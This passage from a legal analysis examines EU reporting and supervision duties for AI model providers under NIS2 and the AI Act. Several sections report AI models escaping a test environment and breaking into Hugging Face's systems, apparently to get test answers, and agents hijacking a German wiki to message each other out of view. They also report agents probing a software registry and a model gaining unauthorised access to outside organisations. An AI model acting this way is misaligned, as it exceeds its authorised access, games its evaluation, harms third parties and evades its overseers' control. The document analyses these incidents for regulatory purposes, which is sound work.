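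If B had left the weights on a shared drive that any contractor could open, it might not meet the third condition, which requires reasonable steps to keep them secret. The weights would then not be a trade secret, and B could use its own poor security to argue that it need not report the theft. That argument would probably fail, because the weights behind a live API are also data related to a cloud service, and a suspected malicious act that compromises such data is always significant.

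The trade-secret criterion therefore matters most for a model that is not yet in service. Weights on a research cluster may have no connection to any cloud service, and the lab still has its own copy, so its direct financial loss is hard to calculate. The trade-secret criterion does not require that calculation. It also applies if the incident could have let someone extract the weights, so an intrusion into the server that holds them is reportable even if it is unclear from the logs whether they were copied.

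The criterion covers only the company's own secrets, so it excludes customers' secrets and any weights that the lab has already published for download. If the intruder took a hospital's fine-tuned model from B's servers, B would have to report the theft as a compromise of cloud data and would probably have to tell the hospital as well.

Under the AI Act, the theft is clearly reportable for a company that follows the Code, which lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty is less clear for other companies, because theft is not among the four results in Article 3(49) and may not cause any immediate physical harm. The company could call the loss of its weights serious harm to property, but whether that term covers a copied file is debatable. On a strict reading, a provider outside the Code could wait to report the theft until a thief used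 the model to hurt someone, when a report would be much less useful. The AI Office would have good reason to reject this reading, since the Act requires the same providers to protect their models against theft.

It is also hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved. B can fix the weakness in its network within days, but it can't retrieve every copy. If the incident lasts as long as the copies exist, B will be sending intermediate reports for years. B and the AI Office could sensibly agree that the incident ends when B has removed the intruder, fixed the weakness and assessed what a thief could do with the model.

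### A two-hour outage

A power fault takes B's API offline from 14:00 to 16:00 on a Wednesday. The outage becomes significant under NIS2 once it lasts more than 30 minutes, so if B's staff are monitoring it, the reporting periods start just after 14:30. The early warning is due by 14:30 on Thursday and the notification by 14:30 on Saturday. These deadlines apply even though nobody attacked B and the service is back before B has sent anything.

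It is less clear whether B must report when only part of its service fails, for example if the chatbot is down for two hours but the API keeps working. If they are separate cloud services, the chatbot is completely unavailable and B must report. If they are one service with two interfaces, its availability is merely limited, and B has to report only if the outage affects more than 5% of the service's EU users. The regulation doesn't explain how to divide a company's products into services. B would do well to decide this in advance, since it will have little time during an outage.

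Counting users is similarly difficult. Under the regulation, affected users include customers with a contract and the people associated with business customers who use the service. If a bank has built B's API into an app with 3 million users, the bank is a single customer, but millions of people may be affected. B may not know how many were using the app that afternoon and would have to estimate.

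The AI Act normally doesn't require a report of an outage like this, because disruption that ends after two hours is not irreversible, even if it stops a hospital's work. The exception is an outage that leads to one of the other listed results. If an emergency call centre relied on B's systemic-risk model to translate calls and a caller died because nobody could understand her, B might have to report the death within ten days of learning that the outage was connected to it. B could dispute whether an unavailable service is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, but the definition covers indirect harm and doesn't require the model to have given a wrong answer.

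Company A would not have to make these NIS2 reports yet if Ireland supervised it, because the 2018 regulations still apply there.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

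Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruder carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

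Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report after working with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

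The incident has had legal consequences in the United States and Europe. In September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit asking a court to stop its agents from hacking again, and called the lawsuit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

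OpenAI has signed the Code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI says it learned of its models' involvement only after Hugging Face's announcement, so the deadline for its first report fell between 21 and 26 July. The reporting duty was already in force, although the Commission could not yet impose fines.

### Whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model he considers was unreleased and tested internally. He also reads the reporting duty in Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. He considers this gap structural because labs do their most demanding tests before release. He proposes that the Commission use the Code,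 guidance or a separate mechanism to clarify how providers should report such incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers have also argued that the research exemption places testing outside the Act.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about this incident but warns that future ones may not be reportable.

The strongest fact in favour of a duty to report is that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market, so it should not cover a test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

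OpenAI could reply in two ways. It has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but this helps little, because the Act's definition includes incidents to which a system contributes indirectly. It could also argue that the version of Sol in the test was not the one on sale, because it ran with weaker safeguards. That argument has some merit, but if removing a safeguard made a released model count as unreleased, a provider could exempt almost any internal test from the Act.

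If only the unreleased model had taken part, Küsters would have the stronger argument. Someone could object that breaking into another company is not "testing", whatever the lab intended. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from its exemption, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an escape badly. Even without the exemption, Article 55 would apply only to a general-purpose model, and the Act's definition leaves out models used for research before release. The Commission's guidelines treat the duties attached to a model as running from its main training run, which might bring the incident under Article 55 if OpenAI later released the model. But a duty to report promptly makes little sense if nobody can tell whether it exists until months afterwards.

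It is also unclear whether the incident was serious enough. Nobody was hurt, and the known losses were limited. HSF Kramer concluded in July that the answer would depend on consequences still under investigation. The Code is again useful because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require injury or a particular amount of damage.

OpenAI notified the AI Office, which is some evidence that it believed it had a duty to, but a cautious company might also report an incident it considered exempt. On balance, the incident seems to have been reportable, because it involved a released model and OpenAI had signed the Code.

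American state laws would probably have required less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report. Three of the four kinds of incident in those laws require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

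### Whether either company had a NIS2 duty

NIS2 has no exemption for testing or for unreleased models, so the dispute about Article 2(8) doesn't arise. Each company's reporting duties depend on whether NIS2 covered it, which country supervised it, and what the intrusion did to its own systems and services.

Hugging Face, an American company, hosts other people's models and datasets, so it may well count as a cloud provider under NIS2 if it is at least medium-sized. In that case, it would have had to report the intrusion where NIS2 was in force, even though its public service kept running. The stolen credentials gave access to internal systems, and a suspected malicious act that compromises data related to a cloud service always counts as a significant incident. Hugging Face had good reason to suspect malice on 16 July, and Delangue's later view that OpenAI had not acted maliciously would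 not remove a duty that had already arisen.

If Hugging Face became aware of the incident on 16 July, its early warning would have been due on 17 July and its notification on 19 July, both before OpenAI came forward. It would have had to report an unknown attacker at first and name OpenAI's models later, in the final report due by 19 August. Reporting in stages is useful when the attacker is identified after the first deadlines. The complaint to law enforcement would not have replaced any of these reports, because NIS2 treats contact with the police as a separate step that states should encourage.

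Hugging Face's duty to report depended on which country supervised it. If that was France, only the 2018 rules applied, and these require reporting when an incident has a substantial impact on the service. Access to a limited set of internal data, with no interruption to the service, probably did not meet that threshold.

OpenAI's position is stranger because its own models were the intruders. They moved through its internal research systems before reaching Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had its own incident under NIS2. But most of the harm fell on Hugging Face. The directive's general test counts considerable damage to others, while the regulation's more exact criteria for cloud providers mostly concern the provider's own losses, data and users. Under those criteria, damage to Hugging Face would not count unless it endangered someone's life or health.

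OpenAI might still have met the financial criterion, because the cost of outside investigators counts as a direct loss, and an inquiry involving CrowdStrike and two research groups could plausibly have cost more than €500,000. OpenAI could also have had to report if the escape gave the models an opportunity to send OpenAI's trade secrets out over the internet. It would be odd for a provider's duty to report to depend on its own investigation bill and not on what its models did to someone else, but the regulation's drafters were evidently thinking of companies as victims.

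Ireland was probably OpenAI's supervising country, in which case none of this bound the company in July. The 2018 Irish regulations would have required it to report an incident with a substantial impact on its cloud service, but as far as is publicly known, the escape did not interrupt ChatGPT or the API. If Ireland supervised OpenAI and France supervised the other company, neither seems to have had an enforceable duty under NIS2 itself.

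Article 30 of NIS2 lets any organisation voluntarily report incidents, threats and near misses, whether or not the directive covers it.

### The German wiki

A second OpenAI incident shows how the AI Act's rules work when a model misbehaves but causes little measurable damage. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

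It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's article is the earlier of the two, so a later filing doesn't explain the contradiction. It gives more detail, naming the official and quoting him on what such reports should contain, but it relies on Reuters for the claim that OpenAI filed.

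If OpenAI did report, it is unclear which deadline applied. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown serious harm to people, property or rights. The Next Web concludes that no deadline obviously applies when a model acts in ways nobody intended but with no concrete consequence. The wiki's owner could object that taking over a website is itself a harm to property. That harm would be hard to call serious if the site was abandoned, but the same behaviour could cause serious harm on a busy site.

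According to Euractiv, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a third case either. Researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, reporting the break-in at Hugging Face and leaving out lesser cases. The Act's definition gives that reading some support because it depends on harm that has occurred, whereas NIS2 more often counts harm that an incident could have caused.

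A narrow reading would exclude lesser cases, which may be the best warning of a worse one. In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, people outside OpenAI also noticed the problem first. Deadlines that start when a provider becomes aware of an incident don't require it to look for one. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote in late November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after such breakouts. That is too strong for the EU, where a duty to report exists, but it fairly describes cases near the edge of the definition.

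### Common templates and the single entry point

National authorities have been using their own forms for NIS2 reports. On 26 May 2026, the NIS2 Cooperation Group, in which member states and the Commission work together, adopted EU-wide templates. The next step is for the Commission to make them mandatory through an implementing act, according to the compliance website *The NIS 2 Directive*. The templates will matter more to a research organisation with laboratories in several countries than to a cloud provider supervised by one.

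The AI Office has a separate template for serious incidents, which the Commission published in November 2025. A provider covered by both laws must therefore fill in two forms for the same theft.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would also create a single entry point, run by ENISA, where companies could submit reports under NIS2, CER, the GDPR, DORA and the EU's rules on electronic identification and trust services. It was still a proposal when the Cooperation Group adopted its templates. The entry point would not take serious-incident reports under the AI Act, but the legislature could add them later, because the design allows other EU laws to use the portal if they provide for it.

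A shared portal can pass one report to several recipients, so it could also cover the AI Act. Leaving the Act out is understandable, because its reports go to the Commission and most of the others go to national authorities, but including it would mean one fewer form to find for a lab that has just lost its weights. The lab would still have to work out which laws applied, because their definitions and deadlines would still differ.

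EU rules already prevent some duplicate reporting. If a state has identified a cloud provider such as Company C as a critical entity, the NIS2 authorities pass its incident reports to the CER authorities, so C doesn't have to report twice. The AI Act also limits duplicate reporting for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. A&O Shearman notes that the Commission accepts in its draft guidance for those systems that one event may be reportable under several laws, and explains how the Act limits the overlap. For example, some providers that already report under equivalent EU rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. Article 55 has no such limit for providers of general-purpose models.

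## Who supervises, and whether the law should name model providers

National authorities supervise model providers under NIS2, and the AI Office supervises them under the AI Act. A national authority can inspect a company's buildings and order audits of its systems. The AI Office can test the model and have it taken off the EU market. The Commission has proposed changes to NIS2 that would lighten supervision of companies like B, but none of these changes adds a category for model providers. Such a category would settle some doubtful cases but bring in few labs that NIS2 doesn't already cover.

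### What national authorities can do

Article 32 of NIS2 lets an authority check an essential entity even if nothing has gone wrong. The authority may visit the premises, make random checks, scan the entity's systems for weaknesses and demand documents. It may also require regular security audits and order an extra one after a significant incident.

The authority can supervise an important entity only once it has some evidence or indication of a breach (Article 33), so a lab in this tier might go years without hearing from its supervisor. A customer's complaint or a newspaper report could be enough for the authority to act. It can then inspect the lab, run security scans and order a targeted audit, but it can't impose regular audits.

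In both tiers, the authority can issue warnings, order the company to correct a fault by a set date, and make it tell customers about a threat or publish details of its breach. For an essential entity, it can also appoint a monitoring officer to oversee compliance for a fixed period.

If an essential entity still ignores an order, the authority can seek to suspend a certificate or authorisation for its services and to temporarily ban its chief executive. The ban is the more serious threat to a lab, because running an API requires no authorisation and suspension would therefore rarely affect it.

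A cloud provider that a member state has identified as a critical entity has the same NIS2 supervisor as any other cloud provider. That supervisor must tell the CER authority when it uses its powers over the provider, and the CER authority can ask it to use them.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. National authorities therefore can't fine a lab for breaching the Act's duties on model security. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

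NIS2 has no counterpart to the AI Office's power to access models. The Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including to source code, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how this works. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rights the regulation gives providers, such as access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings.

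The draft of that regulation went further, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, by letting the Commission suspend a model before making a formal finding and reopen a closed case at any time, for instance if the model's systemic risks changed significantly. A provider should check how the final text treats both powers.

| Power | NIS2, essential entity | NIS2, important entity | AI Office |
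|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes, after signs of a breach | Yes |
| Inspect premises | Yes, including random checks | Yes, after signs of a breach | Not among its powers over model providers |
| Audit systems | Regular, targeted and ad hoc audits | Targeted audits | No; it evaluates the model |
| Order changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove a product from the market | No specific power | No specific power | Can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
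| Seek a temporary ban on managers | Yes, if the company ignores an order | No | No |

A national inspector could visit Company B's data centre and find the room with the model weights unlocked. The AI Office would have to learn this from documents or a complaint. But a national authority has no power designed for finding out whether B's model could help someone attack a power grid, and the answer affects how well B ought to guard the model.

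The power to recall a model is much weaker once the weights are public. If the AI Office made Company D withdraw a dangerous model, D could delete its own files, but the copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Office has few people to use them, though. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and those 40 must cover every systemic-risk model on the EU market. ENISA also supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs.

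### How large the fines can be

For breaches of the NIS2 duties on security and incident reporting, national law must set the maximum fine for an essential entity to at least €10 million or 2% of its group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. Because the whole group's turnover counts, A could not lower its maximum fine by putting its European business in a small Dublin subsidiary.

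The AI Act's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, again whichever is higher. In all three cases the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so the fixed sums set the maximum for smaller labs. The table assumes that A has a turnover of €5 billion and that national law uses the NIS2 minimums.

| Company | Highest fine under NIS2 | Highest fine under the AI Act |
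|---|---|---|
| A | €100 million, or €70 million if NIS2 covers it only for web search | €150 million |
| B | €10 million | €15 million |
| C | 2% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| D | €7 million if it is a research organisation | €15 million |

D's maximum fine under the AI Act equals its entire annual turnover. An actual fine should be far smaller, because both laws require proportionate penalties. The AI Act also requires the Commission to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and to take account of any commitments made under the Code of Practice.

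The AI Act also allows large fines for providers that obstruct supervision, even if their security is excellent. Examples of obstruction include giving a misleading answer to a request for information and refusing access to a model.

### The August 2026 information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

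According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked labs how they protected their models and physical infrastructure, and above all how they would stop humans or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside security advice, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

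More than 30 companies received requests that week, but probably only a few had to answer the questions about theft. Euractiv reports that the larger group had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. A Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gave the same total for requests on safety, security and training, without breaking it down. The two accounts are compatible if the total includes both kinds of request.

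The questions about theft matter because the AI Act requires "adequate" protection without defining it. Answers from several leading labs would let the AI Office compare their practices and see which lab had fallen behind. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' intrusions into other organisations and had sent both companies formal requests, which is still an early stage. As far as is publicly known, no model provider had been fined under the AI Act by early December.

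### How the authorities share information

Neither NIS2 nor the AI Act sets up a dedicated channel between NIS2 authorities and the AI Office. NIS2 requires states to ensure that their cybersecurity authorities cooperate with other bodies, including those under other sector-specific EU laws, but only within the same country. Under the AI Act, some serious-incident reports go to national authorities as well as to the AI Office, but these are the authorities that enforce the AI Act, which may not be the ones that enforce NIS2.

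Article 2(13) of NIS2 adds another obstacle by allowing authorities to exchange confidential business information with the Commission only where this is necessary to apply NIS2. Suppose the Dutch authority audits B and finds that too many engineers can copy the weights. The AI Office would want to see the audit to enforce the AI Act rather than NIS2, so the Dutch authority might need another legal basis, or B's consent, to share it.

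The Commission takes part in the NIS2 Cooperation Group and runs the AI Office, so general knowledge should pass between the two fairly easily. In July 2026 the Commission suggested that the Cooperation Group work with the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the AI Act, to assess how well critical infrastructure is prepared. This cooperation would help more with common threats than with individual cases.

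The proposed single entry point for incident reports would not close the gap either, because it leaves out the AI Act. Member states agreed their position on the wider proposal on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

B should still assume that the authorities may compare its reports. If it told the Dutch authority that it knew about a theft on Monday but told the AI Office that it found out on Thursday, it would have to explain the difference to both.

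### Whether one failure can bring two fines

If B left its weights on a shared drive, a contractor copied them, and both the Dutch authority and the AI Office wanted to fine B, the fines could total up to €25 million, about a fifth of its annual turnover.

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. It can apply to administrative fines if they are punitive and severe enough, as these probably are. The test is whether the facts are the same, so B would not necessarily lose this argument just because the two laws describe the offence differently.

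However, the Court of Justice accepted in *bpost* (2022) that two authorities may punish the same conduct under laws with different aims. In that case, a postal regulator and a competition authority had both fined the Belgian postal company. Double punishment is allowed only if clear rules make it foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties match the seriousness of the offence.

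The two laws have different aims, since NIS2 protects networks and services while this part of the AI Act protects the public from dangerous models. But with no set procedure for working together, the second authority to act could struggle to show that it had coordinated with the first. Its position would be stronger if it waited for the first decision and reduced its own fine accordingly.

If a data protection authority has fined a company under the GDPR, Article 35 of NIS2 bars a NIS2 fine for the same conduct, though the NIS2 authority can still issue orders. There is no matching rule for the AI Act. If the contractor had also copied a model that B fine-tuned on patients' records, a GDPR fine could rule out a fine from the Dutch NIS2 authority but would not automatically rule out one from the AI Office.

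B would have no such defence if the fines concerned different failings. The Dutch authority could fine B for having no tested backups and the AI Office could fine it for the open drive, even if investigators discovered both failings after the same theft.

### How the NIS2 proposal would affect Company B

In January 2026 the Commission proposed amending NIS2 through a new directive, COM(2026) 13. The change that matters most to mid-sized labs is a new size class, the small mid-cap. An Annex I company would be essential on size alone only if it were larger than a small mid-cap. The table's limits for small mid-caps come from heise's *EU Commission continues to tweak NIS2 Directive*.

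| Measure | Company B | Essential today if | Essential under the proposal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 500 | 250 or more | 750 or more |
| Turnover and balance-sheet total | €120 million each | Above €50 million and €43 million | Above €150 million and €129 million |

Meeting either the staff test or the financial test is enough to make a provider an essential entity. B meets both today but would meet neither under the proposal, so it would become an important entity. Its security and reporting duties would stay the same, but its authority could no longer make random checks or require regular audits. Its managers would no longer face a temporary ban, and the maximum fine that national law must allow would drop to at least €7 million.

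B would stay essential if a state identified it as a critical entity, or singled it out under NIS2 because of the harm an outage could cause. It could also outgrow the new class, for example by hiring another 250 people.

The German rule on negligible activities would also matter less under the proposal. The hypothetical Munich lab with 300 staff and a tiny API is an essential entity today if its API counts, but it would then be only an important entity.

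The Commission proposed the new class to reduce the burden on companies and authorities, which makes sense for most mid-sized firms. But headcount is a poor guide to the danger from a stolen model. B could train a systemic-risk model with 500 staff, and the proposal would relax NIS2 supervision of its systems regardless of what was stored on them. The AI Act's duties would not change, so the AI Office would have to do more of the work of checking B's security.

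### The rest of the proposal

Four other changes would affect model providers.

**Representatives.** The duty to appoint a representative would extend beyond digital providers, including to research organisations outside the EU. For example, the AI Act may excuse a Canadian version of Company D from appointing a representative for its open-source models. But if the company counts as a research organisation, NIS2 could now require one because it sells custom models to German clients.

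**National additions.** Where the European Commission has set detailed security rules, states could not add technical, methodological or sectoral requirements for the companies those rules cover. The Commission calls this maximum harmonisation. The Commission has already set such rules for cloud and search providers, so the Netherlands could probably no longer require B to keep its weights in a certain kind of vault. A state could still extend its law to more companies, because the limit applies only to the content of the security measures.

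The Commission would also have to regularly assess whether other types of company need detailed rules. It could therefore write rules for research organisations, which would give D one set of requirements across the EU.

**Certification.** States could require companies to obtain a European certificate for their overall cybersecurity. A certified company would not face regular or targeted audits on matters the certificate covered. It would remain responsible for complying, and an authority could still inspect it or order an extra audit after an incident. The scheme depends on a companion proposal to replace the Cybersecurity Act. A certificate would help B answer customers' questions, but it would not show that B protected its weights well enough to comply with the AI Act.

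ENISA would analyse the risks from companies that operate across borders, and could recommend that national authorities form a joint team to examine one of them. If Ireland supervised a provider whose servers were in Sweden, inspectors from both countries could examine its systems together. ENISA could take part if the authorities asked, but it could not issue orders or fines.

The analysis could cover how far companies in several countries depend on one supplier. It might therefore show that hundreds of hospitals and banks rely on the same model, even though no single authority had noticed.

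Labs might also receive fewer security questionnaires. The Commission would publish guidelines on what covered companies should ask their suppliers, partly to stop those companies from passing their own duties on to small firms that NIS2 doesn't cover.

### No category for model providers

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) adds providers of digital identity wallets and business wallets to the list of organisations under NIS2, along with operators of submarine data cables that NIS2 doesn't already cover. The Commission therefore did consider where the list needed extending. The annex also revises the entries for electricity, hydrogen, transport, healthcare and chemicals, but it has no entry for AI models and leaves the cloud and research categories as they are.

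Parliament and the member states could still add one. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026) shows that by late May member states had discussed the companion regulation in detail but were only about to start on the NIS2 amendments. Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July, planned to continue the work.

Parliament's industry committee was provisionally due to vote in January 2027, and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). The lead lawmaker, Markéta Gregorová, has prioritised certification, supply chains and a stronger ENISA (Tar, 2026, *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*). She also wants closer alignment with other rules.

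Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, and member states would have 12 months after it enters into force to transpose it. B is therefore unlikely to benefit from the new size class before 2028.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published six months after the proposal, concludes that existing laws provide a solid framework if states and companies implement them properly. It relies on the AI Act to control the risks from advanced models and on NIS2 to prepare critical sectors for attacks that use them. The plan describes hospitals and power companies mainly as possible victims, and model providers as companies that the AI Office supervises. It lists the 18 sectors of NIS2 but does not suggest adding another.

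The plan calls for states to transpose NIS2 urgently and to consider advanced AI when they supervise companies. It also includes an EU centre for evaluating models, due in 2027, and a guide, due by the end of 2026, on how labs can give European organisations access to models with strong cyber abilities. The guide will create no new duties for providers.

### The case for naming them

The simplest argument for naming model providers in the law is legal certainty. Whether NIS2 covers A as a cloud provider depends on what "on-demand administration" means, and A's tier could depend on the answer. D's coverage depends on whether its primary goal is commercial research. A new category with a short definition could settle both questions without labs having to wait for a court.

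A second argument for naming model providers is that it could help protect model weights from theft. The Commission's August questions show that it takes such theft seriously, although Virkkunen was relying on the AI Act and did not propose changing NIS2. The AI Act's security duty may never apply to a model that a lab keeps for its own researchers. If NIS2 covered every company that develops very capable models, the lab would have to secure its systems whether or not it released a model.

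Earlier warning is another possible benefit. NIS2 requires a first report within 24 hours, while the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. After a theft of weights, the extra four days could help authorities warn likely targets before the thief used the model.

In its Action Plan, the Commission warns that without its own models, data and computing, Europe will remain a vulnerable user of frontier AI that others can suddenly switch off. It proposes investing in European models, but someone could also use this warning about dependence to argue that hosted models belong among the services NIS2 protects.

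### The case against naming them

The main objection is duplication. B already answers to a national authority as a cloud provider and to the AI Office as the provider of a systemic-risk model, so another label would add paperwork without protecting any more of its systems. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), an opinion from the body that represents employers, workers and other groups, favours coherence over "regulatory accumulation" and calls for one incident report to satisfy every relevant set of rules. The committee was commenting on the whole January package, not on a category for model providers, but its reasoning also applies to such a category.

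DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, has a similar complaint. It welcomes the proposed NIS2 amendments but considers them a minimal response to its members' concerns and calls for more rigorous harmonisation. A new category for model providers would make harmonisation harder unless it came with a single supervisor and common security rules. If the legislature did not add model providers to the Article 26 list of cross-border digital providers, a provider could be supervised by every EU country where it was established.

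The AI Act also looks like the better instrument for most risks from models, and the Commission's Action Plan divides the work along these lines. The AI Office can judge how dangerous a model is, which partly determines how well a lab should protect it. A small national authority might never supervise more than one such lab. But a team of 40 people can't inspect every lab closely, and national authorities already have inspectors with the power to enter buildings. Sharing those inspectors with the AI Office would address this without creating a new category.

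The compliance burden is a weaker objection for large labs, which can afford compliance staff, but a fair one for smaller publishers. A 60-person non-profit that releases small models for translators would have to train its board, document its risks and write recovery plans for a service it doesn't run. The Commission intends the January proposal to help cut companies' administrative costs by 25%, or 35% for smaller companies, and covering such publishers would work against that goal.

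### What a new category would change

A category for model providers would mainly add non-profit publishers of weights and labs that are active in the EU but have no commercial plans, which further weakens the case for it. Large labs that sell hosted models are very probably covered already, and NIS2 then applies to their research clusters too. A lab that develops models for later sale may be covered as a research organisation. A lab in California with no European business would remain out of reach, however powerful its private model.

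The law would also need to define model providers carefully. If the legislature copied the AI Act's definition, the law would cover companies that put models on the market, including a non-profit that gives its weights away and has little reason to worry about theft, but it would miss a lab that keeps its model private, whose weights most need protecting. A definition aimed at theft would have to refer to developing a model, and probably only one above a high threshold such as 10^25 operations.

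Reporting would also need its own rules, because the detailed thresholds for cloud providers barely cover harm that a lab's model does to outsiders. The directive's general test would work better for such cases.

A small amendment would resolve most of the uncertainty. Parliament and the Council could state in the pending directive that the cloud definition includes hosted AI models, which would confirm what the Belgian guidance on SaaS already suggests. The Commission could also add model weights to the assets listed in its detailed rules for cloud providers. Neither step would require creating a new type of entity.

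Private models are a harder problem, but NIS2 is poorly suited to solving it. Even if NIS2 covered a lab that keeps its models private, the lab could still give its weights no more protection than an ordinary business secret. Extending the AI Act's security duty to the most capable internal models would directly address the risk that someone steals and misuses them, and would leave the judgement to the AI Office.
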